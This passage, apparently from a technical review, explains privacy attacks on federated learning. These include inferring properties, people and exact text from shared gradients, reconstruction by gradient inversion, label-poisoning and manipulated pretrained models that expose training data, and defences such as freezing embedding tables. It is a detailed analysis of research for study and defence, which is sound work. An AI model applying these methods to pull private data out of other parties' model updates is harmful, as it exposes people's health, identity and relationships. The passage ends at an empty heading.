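The adversary's photos also came from the same collection as the target's, with the same format and cropping. The same people may have appeared in both sets, since the collection has more than twice as many photos as people. A real adversary would have to find photos similar enough to Bob's without knowing what Bob's look like. Melis and colleagues say that any large labelled dataset will do for generic properties such as gender. This is plausible, but the face experiment did not test it.

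Li and colleagues repeated the attack with nearly the same recipe, including max pooling and a forest of 50 trees, on five other datasets. Each private batch held 16 records that all shared the property, and the adversary had 1,000 auxiliary records. When the adversary combined several rounds, these were the results:

| Main task | Property | Correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, from census records | Gender | −0.199 | 0.99 |
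| Mortality risk, from medical claims | Gender | −0.112 | 0.83 |
| Emotion, from speech | Speaker's gender | −0.013 | 0.90 |
| Smiling, from photos | High cheekbones | 0.690 | 1.00 |
| Age group, from photos | Ethnicity | −0.179 | 0.92 |

The cheekbones result is weak evidence of unintended leakage, because cheekbones and smiling have a correlation of 0.69, so the smile labels already reveal much of the answer. The speech result is the strongest evidence of the five, because the correlation there is almost zero. These tests use uniform batches, as in 2018, and draw the auxiliary records from the same dataset as the training data. They do show that the attack was not limited to one face dataset.

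In the same study, Li and colleagues ran the attack on the census and medical records with and without gender as a column in the data. It worked about equally well both times. Other columns are related to gender, so the model's representation of a record still differs between men and women. Deleting a sensitive field before training, a common precaution, therefore gives it little protection when the remaining fields predict it.

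### A repetition, one layer at a time

Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes*, wanted to know which layers of a model leak information so that they could encrypt only those layers, since encrypting a whole model during training is slow. This plan made sense for membership inference because the last layer leaked far more than the others.

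For property inference they repeated the face experiment with the same network, using gender as the main task and race "black" as the property. This pairing had a perfect score in 2018. They gave the forest the gradient of only one layer, in batches of 32, and balanced the test so that guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. They then retrained the gender classifier and repeated the attack, for a total of four runs. The accuracy in per cent was as follows.

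| Run | Convolutional 1 | Convolutional 2 | Convolutional 3 | Fully connected 1 | Fully connected 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.9 | 81.4 | 88.1 | 95.1 | 81.7 |
| 2 | 60.3 | 74.3 | 72.0 | 53.2 | 56.1 |
| 3 | 63.3 | 69.6 | 79.1 | 66.3 | 55.9 |
| 4 | 86.7 | 93.4 | 91.8 | 99.9 | 96.0 |

No layer was consistently safe or leaky. The first fully connected layer revealed race almost perfectly in the fourth run and hardly at all in the second, although the network's design had not changed. The differences between runs were larger than those between layers. In the fourth run every layer leaked heavily, while in the second even the leakiest layer allowed only 74 per cent. Chance events in training, such as the random starting weights, seem to decide much of how visible a property is in the gradients.

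This does not refute the 2018 result, because Melis and colleagues gave their forest the gradients of all layers together, and several weak signals may add up to a strong one. But the wide spread across these four runs makes their single AUC of 1.0 look less reliable. Their table of face results doesn't show how much the scores vary between training runs.

The repeated runs also only partly match the t-SNE plots. If the lower layers separate photos by race and the top separates them by gender, the lower layers should leak more. They did in the second and third runs, but not in the first and fourth. However, the plots show representations, while the adversary sees those representations multiplied by errors, which develop differently in each run. *Layer-wise Characterization of Latent Information Leakage in Federated Learning* (2020) had already criticised earlier work for studying only the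 forward pass. It proposed ranking layers by "usable" information, which counts only what a given family of attack models could extract from the gradient, because the standard measure, Shannon's mutual information, does not properly capture the risk. Given the variation between the four runs, a ranking of layers computed on one trained model may not hold for the next.

Mazzone and colleagues found one property that the attack could not infer. They trained a network to recognise handwritten letters, with upper and lower case sharing a class, and tried to infer the case. No layer or combination of layers gave an accuracy significantly above 50 per cent. They offer no explanation, but the reason may be that no single shape distinguishes capitals from small letters, whereas glasses look much the same on everybody. "A" differs from "a" in one way and "G" from "g" in another, and "O" and "o" differ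 mainly in size. Melis and colleagues had already noted that the attack fails if the model doesn't internally separate the features associated with a property.

They also attacked the face model every ten epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training data. The leak was substantial from the start and tended to grow, though not steadily, whereas Li and colleagues saw a decline. Both results could be right, because the errors shrink during training while the representation may come to separate the property more sharply, and which effect is stronger can differ between models. Membership inference on a network for handwritten digits did clearly better than guessing only after 90 epochs, when the model had had time to memorise its examples. Property inference can evidently work before then.

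### Can the adversary rebuild the photos instead?

An adversary who could reconstruct Bob's photos from his gradient would hardly need a property classifier, because the photos would show the glasses and every other visible property. The adversary would need no auxiliary data and would not have to choose a property in advance. Zhu, Liu and Han demonstrated such an attack in 2019 and called the leaks found by Melis and colleagues "shallow" by comparison. The attack adjusts random images and labels until they produce the observed gradient, similar to the search Wang and colleagues used to make artificial images for their generator. Researchers now call this gradient inversion, and *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists extensions to large batches, to updates from several rounds and to text.

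The conditions of the face experiment are bad for the method, however. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, tested it on several image collections and found that it got worse with larger batches, higher resolution, more complicated networks and better-trained models. They also derive a bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of pixels. The proof assumes a much simpler search problem than a real network poses, but the experiments show the same trend.

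Reconstruction also gets worse when images in a batch share a label. Guo and colleagues reconstructed batches of four small images and scored the results by structural similarity, where 1 means identical. The score fell from 0.74 when all four images had different labels to 0.41 when all four had the same label. Images of the same class produce similar gradients, which makes them hard for the search to distinguish. When a gender classifier has two classes and trains on batches of 32, each batch has at least 16 photos with the same label.

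Even a batch of one image is often safe from reconstruction. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on five modern networks trained on photos of 224 by 224 pixels, with one image per batch and the correct label given to the adversary. Only Swin-T yielded a partly recognisable picture, and adding a second image to the batch reduced that reconstruction almost entirely to noise.

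To find out why, Valadi and colleagues followed a straight path from random noise to the true image. At each point they checked whether a step towards the true image improved the match between gradients more than the best of ten random steps of the same length. For three networks that detect objects in photos, the best random step improved the match more in 88 to 97 per cent of cases during normal training. In those cases, a search that starts from noise has nothing to guide it. In other networks the step towards the true image did improve the match most, but the search still failed, probably because many different images fit the same gradient about equally well. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, also judge the threat to practical systems to be limited.

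Valadi and colleagues warn that their conclusions do not cover small convolutional networks with low-resolution images, which are common in medical imaging. The 2018 face model was a network of this kind. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) describes a method for recovering several images from one gradient of a convolutional network with a fully connected layer, a design much like the face model's. The method calculates the images from the gradients of that layer's weights and biases, without a long search.

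A calculation of this kind uses the same product, δh, as the property attack. A bias is a weight whose input is always 1, so its gradient is just the error, δ. If a layer processes a single photo, dividing a weight's gradient, δh, by the bias's gradient gives h exactly. With several photos in the batch, the division gives a mixture of their values. In the example with glasses on the first two of four people, the weight's gradient is 0.075 and the bias's gradient is the average error, 0.1, so the quotient is 0.75, which is not the value for any of the photos. The quotient for a batch without glasses is 0, so the result still shows that the batch includes glasses, even though it doesn't recover h for any photo.

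A dishonest server can separate the mixed photos by inserting an extra layer designed so that each photo activates its own unit. Dividing that unit's weight gradient by its bias gradient then recovers the photo. Guo and colleagues recovered at least 60 of 64 images this way, even when all 64 were in one batch. But the participants can see that the model has changed, and a fellow participant who only observes the training cannot carry out this attack.

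Image generators offer another way around the difficulty, but they also lead back to class-wide features. Guo and colleagues tested an attack that searches the outputs of a pre-trained image generator for one that fits the gradient. It produced convincing pictures of the right kind of object whatever the batch size. It still did so when they replaced the gradient with random noise, as long as it knew the labels, so the pictures came from the label and the generator. If such an attack were applied to Bob's gradient, it could return a good picture of some woman, but whether she wore glasses would depend on the generator's training data, not on Bob's album.

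Property inference and reconstruction differ most in how batch size affects them. Li and colleagues found that property inference improved as batches grew, provided that all records in a batch shared the property. The differences between records average out, while the effect of the shared property remains. Reconstruction gets harder because each additional photo adds unknown pixels while the gradient stays the same length. A participant who uses large batches to prevent reconstruction may therefore make it easier to infer what the photos have in common.

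This matters for how regulators assess such systems. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection concluded that the shared weights might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the project was not extended. Valadi and colleagues argue that such fears are often exaggerated, at least for image models. But they note that their results do not show that gradients are free of private information, and they list attribute signals among the leaks that still need study. Even if a hospital rules out reconstruction, its partner might still be able to tell which batches came from, say, the psychiatric ward.

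## One person's photos in a gender classifier's training data

An adversary who finds glasses in Bob's batches learns little about anyone in particular, because many people wear glasses. Finding Alice's photos there reveals a connection between her and Bob. It is also harder, because the batch property classifier has to detect one person's face instead of a feature that thousands of faces share.

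Melis and colleagues tested this on FaceScrub, a collection of 76,541 small colour photos of 530 people. They kept the 18,809 photos of the 100 people with the most photos and split these evenly between the target participant and the adversary. The main task was gender classification, and they used the same network as for Labeled Faces in the Wild.

### How much of a batch has to show the person

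The adversary looked for the five people with the most photos, numbered 0 to 4. Half of the target's batches included the person, who appeared in 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the photos in those batches. Training ran for 3,000 steps. When the person appeared in 50 per cent of the photos, the AUC was above 0.8 for persons 0, 1 and 3, and it approached 1 with larger shares. Persons 2 and 4 were evidently harder to find. The paper's introduction gives an AUC of 0.9 for the 50 per cent share, which cannot hold for all five people.

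These scores alone do not prove that the attack recognised a face, because it may have relied partly on gender labels. Each person in FaceScrub has one gender label. If half of a 32-photo batch shows one man, and half of the remaining photos also show men, the batch has about 24 photos of men, against 16 in an ordinary batch. An adversary who knew nothing about faces but could count the gender labels in every batch would reach an AUC of about 0.99. The gradient does not show the labels directly, however, and for some people the attack did much worse than such a count would.

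Half a batch is also a lot for one person. A friend who appears in every tenth photo of Bob's album would appear in about three photos of a random batch. Melis and colleagues tested batches with that few photos of the person, but the good scores they report for faces begin when the person's photos make up half the batch. A friend could fill half a batch if Bob's phone trained on photos in the order he took them, for example after a weekend together.

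### When the person appears

A second FaceScrub experiment makes it possible to separate the face from the gender label. Melis and colleagues trained the model for 2,500 steps and scheduled when the target's photos appeared.

| Steps | Who appears in the target's photos |
|---|---|
| 0 to 500 | Person 0 |
| 500 to 1,000 | Person 1 |
| 1,000 to 1,500 | Neither |
| 1,500 to 2,000 | Person 0 |
| 2,000 to 2,500 | Person 1 |

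The adversary trained one classifier each for persons 0, 1 and 2. Persons 0 and 1 got the highest scores in the stretches where they appeared. Person 2, who never appeared in the target's data, got very low scores throughout.

Gender labels alone are unlikely to produce this pattern. Among three people, at least two have the same label. If these were persons 0 and 1, an attack that only counted labels would have given both of them high scores in all four of their stretches. If person 2 shared a label with one of the others, person 2's score would have risen whenever that other person appeared. Melis and colleagues report neither result, so the attack probably used something about the faces.

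In Melis and colleagues' test on a young-adult detector, the adversary's scores tracked the batches with people of the same gender. The detector was a larger, ten-layer network trained on 18,000 ordinary snapshots of one to three people from People in Photo Album, a dataset of public Flickr albums. Melis and colleagues describe the same-gender property as a step toward inferring social relationships, since two people who keep appearing together may be a couple. However, they do not say whether photos of one person counted as having the property. If they did, the attack could have succeeded partly by distinguishing portraits from group pictures.

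The adversary can date such a change because every participant downloads a new version of the model at each step and can record the time. Suppose the score for Alice rises at step 500, on the evening of 3 June. That would mean Bob's phone began training on photos of Alice at about that time. The adversary may already know that Bob returned from a conference that afternoon, and that Alice had told her family she was somewhere else. The date connects the photos to the conference, even though the model and its training have nothing to do with it. It can be just as revealing when a property disappears, for instance if photos of Bob's wife stop appearing.

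The date only marks when the phone used the photos, which may be long after Bob took them. The schedule also helped the adversary, because each person appeared for 500 steps in a row and the target held only about a hundred photos of each, so the same photos came up repeatedly. New photos mixed with years of old ones would leave a fainter trace. *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* (2023), a survey, lists changing data as an obstacle to earlier attacks, because the property comes and goes unpredictably and the updates become harder to tell apart.

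### Training the model to separate the person

So far the adversary has only observed. In active inference, the adversary also trains the shared model to treat photos of Alice differently from all others:

1. The adversary adds a second output to the last layer of their own copy of the model. It predicts whether a photo has the property, in this case whether it shows Alice.
2. They train this copy on auxiliary photos that each carry two labels, y for gender and p for the property, and minimise a weighted sum of the two losses.
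3. They send the server the resulting gradient for the shared weights. The extra output stays on their own machine.
4. The target trains as usual, and the adversary applies the batch property classifier to the target's updates.

Melis and colleagues print the weighted sum as

L = α·L(x, y; θ) + (1 − α)·L(x, p; θ)

Here α multiplies the loss on the main task. An adversary with α = 1 would therefore behave like an honest participant, and one with α = 0 would ignore gender and train on the property alone. The reported results fit the opposite arrangement. Melis and colleagues treat α = 0 as the passive attack and find that the AUC increases with α, which makes sense if α is the weight on the property:

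L = (1 − α)·L(x, y; θ) + α·L(x, p; θ)

The second output changes the shared model through h, the last shared layer's representation of a photo. Suppose this output computes q = σ(v·h), where v is its own list of weights and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The label p is 1 for photos of Alice and 0 for all others. With the usual loss for a yes-or-no question, the gradient with respect to h is (q − p)v, so a training step moves h in the direction of v for photos of Alice and in the opposite direction for the rest. After many steps, the representations of Alice's photos are separate from the rest. The target's gradient is a product of errors and representations, so it now differs more clearly between batches with and without her.

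To test this, Melis and colleagues used person 4, one of the two who had been hard to find. Person 4 appeared in a single batch and made up half of it. At α = 0.7, the representations of person 4's photos formed a tighter group than at α = 0. The test covered one person and two participants, and Melis and colleagues used only the passive attack in their experiments with more participants. In a larger group, the server adds up more gradients, so the adversary's gradient should have less influence on the model.

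Melis and colleagues still call this adversary "honest-but-curious", a term from cryptography for someone who follows the protocol but tries to learn more than they should. The term restricts the messages a party may send, but not the data or loss used to compute them. A server that only checks whether messages have the right form would not detect this adversary.

An adversary can also change the other factor in the gradient, the error. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) did this with a method they called poisoning-assisted property inference. Their adversary is an ordinary participant who wants to know if and when a property appears in other people's data. According to *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), another survey, the attack changes labels to distort the shared model's decision boundary, which makes the other participants reveal more about the property.

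Suppose the gender classifier gives a 95 per cent chance that Alice is a woman. The error at its output is then 0.05, and her photos barely affect Bob's gradient. If the adversary trains on photos of Alice with the label "man" until the classifier gives only a 30 per cent chance that she is a woman, the error on Bob's correctly labelled photos of her rises to 0.7, fourteen times as large. Bob's phone then computes a larger gradient to correct the error, from which the adversary can tell that he has photos of her. Hitaj and colleagues used a false label in much the same way to sharpen their generated images. The method should also help late in training, when errors on most photos have become small. However, the shared model gets worse at classifying Alice, which somebody may notice.

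### Does anyone in the group hold her data?

An adversary may not see Bob's updates separately, and Alice's data may be spread over several participants, as when a patient has records at three hospitals that train a model together. Suri, Kanani and colleagues (2022), in *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, therefore asked whether a person's data occur anywhere in the federation, the whole group of participants. Their adversary needs no gradients for this subject-level inference.

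Suri and colleagues used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters by 3,500 people. The main task was to recognise the character, so the writer's identity was a subset property. They included 1,750 of the writers in training and spread each one's samples over 16 participants. Half of each writer's samples went into training, and the adversary used the rest. They trained the model for 100 rounds with model averaging.

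The simpler of the two attacks assumes that a model does better on a person whose other samples were in its training data. The adversary runs the model on the samples they hold from one writer and counts how many have a loss below a threshold. The second attack needs access to the model after every training round. It adds up the loss over all these samples and counts the rounds in which the sum fell, since the loss should fall more steadily for writers in the training data. It did slightly better than the first, but the difference was negligible in most cases.

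With the simple attack, the adversary answered correctly for 82 per cent of the writers, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Suri and colleagues mostly report the F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of members that the attack finds. Their score of 0.83 is less impressive than it sounds, because an adversary who answers "yes" for every writer would score 0.67 when half of them are members. The attack did well after as few as two rounds, long before the model could have memorised individual samples. Using the exact training samples helped only a little.

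To set the threshold, the adversary needs a few people whose participation they already know about, and an adversary who is also a participant can take some from their own data. Suri and colleagues normally assumed 100 people with known participation. The attack still reached an F1 score of about 0.8 with five, but was close to guessing with only one.

They also compared the joint model with models that each participant trained alone. The joint model exposed the writers more, and it made no difference whether the participants had pooled their data or used federated learning. A hospital that joins a federation may therefore raise the risk for its patients even though it never shares their records.

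The attack failed on a model trained to predict the next letter in Shakespeare's plays. The plays' 660 characters stood in for people, and half of them had their lines in the training data. The adversary was right 50 per cent of the time, and only 51 per cent when it had the exact training lines. The model's losses were almost identical for characters inside and outside the training data, probably because they all use the alphabet in much the same way. This method can detect a person only if their data differ from other people's in a way that affects the main task.

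Suri and colleagues built 720 artificial federations to test how much the attack depends on such conditions. It did no better than guessing in half of them and reached F1 scores of up to about 0.95 in the rest. These results are upper bounds, because the adversary knew the membership status of a large number of people. The risk was highest with many features per record, networks of at least three hidden layers, 20 or more rounds of training, and data in which a person's values repeat, as in a shopping basket.

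### Finding a person in a finished model

Once training is over, there may be no updates to inspect. In *Manipulating Transfer Learning for Property Inference*, Tian, Suya and colleagues (2023) tested whether an adversary could still tell if a gender classifier's training set of 10,000 photos included a given person. The classifier was built by transfer learning, which reuses the lower layers of a published model, in this case a face recogniser, and trains only the rest. The adversary was whoever published the face recogniser.

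| Photos of the person among 10,000 | AUC, ordinary face recogniser | AUC, manipulated face recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 1.0 |

With an ordinary recogniser, the best attacks tested were no better than guessing. This is very different from the 2018 results, but a person who fills half of one batch is much easier to find than one who accounts for one photo in a thousand over all of training.

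The adversary trains the recogniser so that some of the units feeding the new layers are zero for every photo that does not show Alice, and clearly above zero for photos that do. As in the earlier glasses example, a zero input means a zero gradient, so the weights attached to these units stay at their starting values unless Alice's photos are in the training data. An adversary who knows the starting values can compare them with the final ones. Otherwise, the adversary can check how widely the final weights are spread, because random starting values are usually small and training on Alice's photos spreads them out.

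The manipulation lowered accuracy by less than 1 per cent, but the many zeros make it easy to detect. Tian and colleagues therefore built a second version without them, which evaded standard anomaly tests in nearly all cases. For the gender classifier, it still gave an AUC above 0.95 when at least 50 of the 10,000 photos showed the person. The adversary must choose Alice before anyone trains the gender classifier and have many photos of her when training the recogniser. Tian and colleagues recommend using pre-trained models only from trusted providers.

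Abascal and colleagues studied a model that nobody had manipulated. In their main experiment, the training data included 22 photos of each of 256 people from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photos. A shared network learned to turn photos into representations, and a separate final layer for each person predicted facial attributes from them. The adversary could submit photos and see only the resulting representations. They submitted several photos of one person and measured either how similar the representations were or how much they varied. Abascal and colleagues repeated this for 256 people outside the training data, and did the same with handwriting from 128 writers and posts by 128 users of the programming forum Stack Overflow.

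The first column of results below is for an adversary who had some of the actual training examples, and the second is for one who had only other examples from the same person. Both used the similarity measure and classified the higher-scoring half of the people as members, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Data | Right with training examples | Right with other examples |
|---|---|---|
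| CelebA photos | 80% | 52.4% |
| Handwriting | 61.1% | 53.2% |
| Stack Overflow posts | 98.7% | 58.2% |

With false alarms limited to 1 per cent, the difference was larger still. On CelebA, the adversary identified 61.2 per cent of members using their training photos and 2.9 per cent using other photos of them. On Stack Overflow, the figures were 98.5 and 8.2 per cent. Users there tend to write about few topics, which may be why other posts by the same user helped more than other photos of the same celebrity.

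Abascal and colleagues explain the gap with a simplified case in which the "model" is just an average. Suppose T people contribute N photos each, and each photo is a list of d numbers. People differ from one another with variance τ², and the photos of one person differ among themselves with variance σ². The adversary measures how closely the average of the photos they hold lines up with the published average, relative to the true average of the population. For a person outside the data, the expected result is zero. For a person in the data it is

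(d/T)·(τ² + σ²/N) with training photos, and (d/T)·τ² with other photos

The term τ² reflects what distinguishes Alice from other people, and it helps both adversaries. The term σ²/N reflects incidental features of the particular photos, such as lighting and pose, and helps only an adversary who has those photos. This term matters most when each person contributes few photos. Part of the measured gap between the adversaries arises because, on CelebA, the one with training photos used eight per person and the other used only four.

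The handwriting results look inconsistent with those of Suri and colleagues, whose adversary was right about 82 per cent of writers without having any training samples. But that adversary had about 70 other samples from a typical writer, rather than eight. It also saw the model's predictions on the main task and knew the correct answer for 100 people. How much an adversary can learn about Alice seems to depend at least as much on how much of her data it already has as on the model.

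*Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition* (2026) covers 180 face recognition models. Two earlier studies of the same question covered six and four, and with so few models it is difficult to separate the effect of a design choice from chance.

### The photos an adversary needs

To infer whether Alice's photos were in the training data, an adversary needs other photos of her. The FaceScrub experiments split one collection evenly between the target and the adversary, so each had roughly a hundred photos of each person. A stranger would rarely have that many photos of Alice, but a former partner, an employer with a staff directory or anyone who follows her public account might.

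The same condition limits people who look for a person's data with good intentions. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) discusses image generators that offenders may have trained on nonconsensual sexual images of real people or on images of child sexual abuse. An investigator may find it more useful to ask whether the training data included a certain person than a certain image. But the investigator has to know whom to look for, and may not know this when a suspect model comes from an unknown source.

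*NAMESAKES* (2026) tests whether a text-to-image model has learned a coherent identity for a named person, using only the model's outputs and no photos of that person. This is possible because the model accepts a name as input, whereas a gender classifier accepts only photos.

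## Doctors and authors in the training texts of a review classifier

Text models leak information about their training data more directly than image classifiers do. An adversary can often read which words were in a batch from the gradient of a text model's first layer, without training anything. Melis and colleagues used these words to infer what kind of doctor a review was about and who wrote it, even though the shared model learned only to predict the reviewer's rating.

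### A list of the words in the batch

A text model has to turn words into numbers before it can calculate with them. For this it uses an embedding table, which has one row of numbers for every word in the vocabulary. When "knee" occurs in a review, the model looks up the row for "knee" and passes it to the next layer. The numbers in the table are weights, so training adjusts them too. If E_w is the row for word w, and eᵢ is the row that the model looked up at position i in the batch, then

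∂L/∂E_w = Σ ∂L/∂eᵢ, summed over the positions i where the word is w

A word that does not occur in the batch has no positions to add up, so the gradient of its row is exactly zero.

In this example, the vocabulary has five words, the table has two numbers per row, and the batch contains two reviews, "great knee doctor" and "slow doctor". The second column below gives invented errors that the next layer might pass back to each position. The gradient is their sum divided by two, because the loss is an average over the two reviews.

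| Word | Errors passed back | Gradient of the row |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | (−0.3, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.1) | (−0.1, 0.15) |
| great | (0.2, −0.1) | (0.1, −0.05) |
| knee | (0.1, 0.3) | (0.05, 0.15) |
| rash | none | (0, 0) |
| slow | (−0.4, 0.2) | (−0.2, 0.1) |

Anyone who sees this gradient can tell that the batch contained every word in the vocabulary except "rash". The zeros do not show the order of the words or which words appeared in the same review. A batch of the reviews "great doctor" and "slow knee doctor" would produce the same list of words.

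An embedding table acts like a layer with a separate unit for every word, each as clear-cut as the glasses unit in the earlier example. Errors could still cancel, as they did there. But in the models that Melis and colleagues trained on reviews, each word's row has 100 numbers, and the errors would have to cancel for all of them.

### The doctor's specialty and the reviewer's identity

Melis and colleagues took 17,938 reviews of ten types of medical specialist from the review site Yelp. The main task was to predict each review's rating, from 1 to 5. The vocabulary was the 3,000 most frequent words, and the two participants trained for 3,000 steps. As with the faces, half of the target's batches contained only reviews with the property, here a certain specialty, and the other half contained none.

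The adversary needed auxiliary reviews only to learn how to infer a property from a word list. The batch property classifier was a logistic regression, which gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in the list and turns the total into a probability. Its AUC was almost perfect. The words with the largest weights included "mental", "depression" and "sessions" for psychiatrists; "knee", "shoulder" and "injury" for orthopaedists; and "pregnancy", "birth" and "ultrasound" for obstetricians.

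Uniform batches make such words easy to find. Suppose one cardiology review in ten contains the word "cardiologist", but only one in 200 other reviews does. The word would then appear in 97 per cent of batches of 32 cardiology reviews and in 15 per cent of batches of 32 other reviews, and a handful of words like it would be enough to tell the two kinds of batch apart. A batch with one cardiology review and 31 reviews of other doctors would probably not contain the word. Melis and colleagues did not test mixed batches for specialties.

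They say that any texts containing words typical of the specialties would work as auxiliary data. Most of the words in their classifier support this, since they are ordinary medical vocabulary. A few look like the names of local businesses, such as "SimonMed" for radiologists and "Edgepark" for urologists, and would help only an adversary whose reviews come from the same places as the target's.

Yelp reviews are public, so in this experiment they stand in for private texts, such as messages typed on a phone. A doctor's specialty can reveal as much as a diagnosis in those texts.

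They did test mixed batches for authorship, using 16,207 reviews by Yelp's ten most prolific reviewers. The main task was again to predict the rating. When 30 per cent of the reviews in a batch came from the target author, the AUC was above 0.95 for every author they tried. The face attack needed about half the batch to come from the target person, and still did not work well for everyone.

The author test was easier than it would be in practice, because the adversary only had to tell one writer from nine others and had about 800 reviews by each on average. The word lists may also reflect what people write about more than how they write. Someone who reviews restaurants in one city will keep mentioning its streets and dishes, and an adversary could mistake another regular customer for that reviewer.

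### Checking for an exact record

The word lists also allow a simple form of membership inference. If all the words of a given text are on the list for some batch, the adversary infers that the text was in the training data.

This test never misses a text that was in the batch, because all of the text's words were in the batch too. Recall, the share of training records that the adversary finds, is therefore always 1, and all the errors are false positives. In the example above, "slow knee doctor" passes the test although nobody wrote that review.

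False alarms become more common as batches grow, because a longer word list covers more texts by chance. Melis and colleagues measured precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct. On the Yelp health reviews, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, it fell from 0.92 with batches of 32 to 0.62 with batches of 512.

The other test used Foursquare, an app in which people record the places they visit. The "words" were 30,000 locations in New York, each record listed the places one person had visited, and the main task was to predict the person's gender. Precision was 0.99 with batches of 100, 0.91 with batches of 500, and 0.62 with batches of 2,000.

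If half of the tested records were in the training data, labeling every record as training data gives a precision of 0.5. On that assumption, a precision of 0.99 means that about 1 in 100 records from outside the training data is wrongly labeled as part of it, and a precision of 0.62 means that about 61 in 100 are.

Inference from location records loses less accuracy in large batches because few people visit the same set of places. An adversary can tell whether somebody in the batch went to a particular clinic, which is a subset property, by looking at one row of the table.

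### A model that had not overfitted

A model overfits when it adapts so closely to its training examples that it does worse on new ones. Many membership attacks on trained models depend on that difference in performance. If property inference did too, the usual steps to reduce overfitting would do much to prevent it.

Melis and colleagues tested whether an adversary could infer an author's gender from a shared model that was learning to tell positive from negative reviews. They used 1,412 Dutch-language reviews by students, most of them from Antwerp. The attack reached an AUC of 0.98 after two epochs, or only about 120 updates with batches of 12 and half the corpus for each participant. The model's accuracy on unseen reviews was high and kept rising with further training, so the model had not overfitted. The attack also kept improving.

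Property inference does not require overfitting, because the embedding table's row for a word gets a non-zero gradient the first time the word occurs, before the model could have memorised anything. Overfitting may still be harmful, but a participant cannot take good results on new data as a sign that the updates are safe.

### Three cheap defences

Participants can share only some of their gradient entries, which also saves bandwidth. When they shared all entries, the adversary inferred whether the students came from the Antwerp region with an AUC of 0.93, which fell to 0.84 when they shared 10 per cent. For the author's gender, the AUC fell only from 0.93 to 0.90.

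The structure of the table helps explain why so much survives. In the model for the student reviews, each row has 320 numbers. If a participant shares a random tenth of all entries, the chance of sharing none from a given row is practically zero, and one non-zero number reveals the word. Sharing only the largest entries doesn't help either, because the entries of absent words are all zero and would be shared last.

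Dropout switches off random units during training, usually to prevent overfitting. Melis and colleagues found that it strengthened the attack, though they had hoped it would give the adversary less information. As they increased the share of units switched off from 10 to 90 per cent, the adversary's AUC for region rose from 0.94 to 0.99, while the model's own AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.84. They suggest that dropping random features makes the remaining ones carry more information and the participants' updates differ more. They also placed the dropout above the embedding table, where it cannot hide which rows the batch used.

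A third idea is to let the model use only common words, so that the lists reveal less about any one text. Google's federated keyboard used a fixed vocabulary of 5,000 words. Melis and colleagues tried this against the membership test.

| Data | Vocabulary | Precision of the attack | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student reviews | 4,000 words | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Student reviews | 500 words | 0.82 | 0.84 |
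| Foursquare | 30,000 locations | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Foursquare | 3,000 locations | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Foursquare | 1,000 locations | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Reducing the Foursquare data to 3,000 locations weakens the attack, but the model can then no longer distinguish men from women. On the student reviews, the attack still mostly works with only 500 words.

A small vocabulary should be even less effective against property inference. The attack on doctors' specialties used only the 3,000 most frequent words, which included "knee" and "pregnancy". A participant could delete these words too, but they help in understanding a review, and other words would also indicate the specialty.

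### Freezing the embedding table

*Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* (2022) extended the attack from word lists to sentences. It uses a language model to build the most plausible sentences from the list, then reorders the words to improve the match. The paper also proposes a simple defence, which is to leave the embedding table unchanged during training so that participants have no gradient for it to share. This lowers accuracy when a model starts from scratch, because the rows stay at their random starting values, but much less when participants continue from a public model whose table is already good.

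*Subword Embedding from Bytes Gains Privacy without Sacrificing Accuracy and Complexity* (2024) proposes calculating the numbers that represent each piece of a word from a table whose rows stand for bytes instead of words. Bytes are the units in which computers store text, and almost any batch of reviews would use most of the common ones.

In some models, the list is less accurate even without a defence. A language model that predicts the next word needs a table for its output as well as its input, and many models, especially small ones meant for phones, use the same table for both. Each prediction compares all the words in the vocabulary, so every row of a shared table gets a nonzero gradient. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, measured the difference on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From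 a model with separate tables, they recovered 866 of the 921 tokens in the training texts, with no false ones. From GPT-2, which has a shared table, they recovered 875 of 906, but only about a fifth of the tokens on their list were in the training texts.

The adversary is an ordinary participant who sees only the other participants' combined update. In the main test, four other participants each trained on 32 short film reviews. The adversary builds candidate sentences from the word list, calculates the gradient each would have caused, and accepts a sentence if its gradient fits the observed one at the same scale for several of its words. The adversary then subtracts the gradients of the accepted sentences and searches the remainder. The first pass found 51 of the 128 sentences and seven more passes found another 49, all exactly right.

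Valadi and colleagues found that reconstruction usually fails for photos in batches of this size. Text is easier to reconstruct because its tokens come from a limited set, so the adversary can test a guess and know whether it is correct. With a photo, a nearly correct guess looks much like a correct one. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered almost nothing once the combined update covered too many tokens for the size of the model. On GPT-2, a reduced version of their attack found few sentences, and a third of those it accepted were wrong. Clipping the gradients, a common precaution, did not affect the attack, but adding noise stopped it.

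Freezing the embedding table does not protect the gradients of other layers. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) recovered text from Gemma-3-4B, a Google language model, without its embedding gradient. They used the gradients of the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text, and still recovered part of the text after adding a small amount of noise.

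### Updates from small adapters

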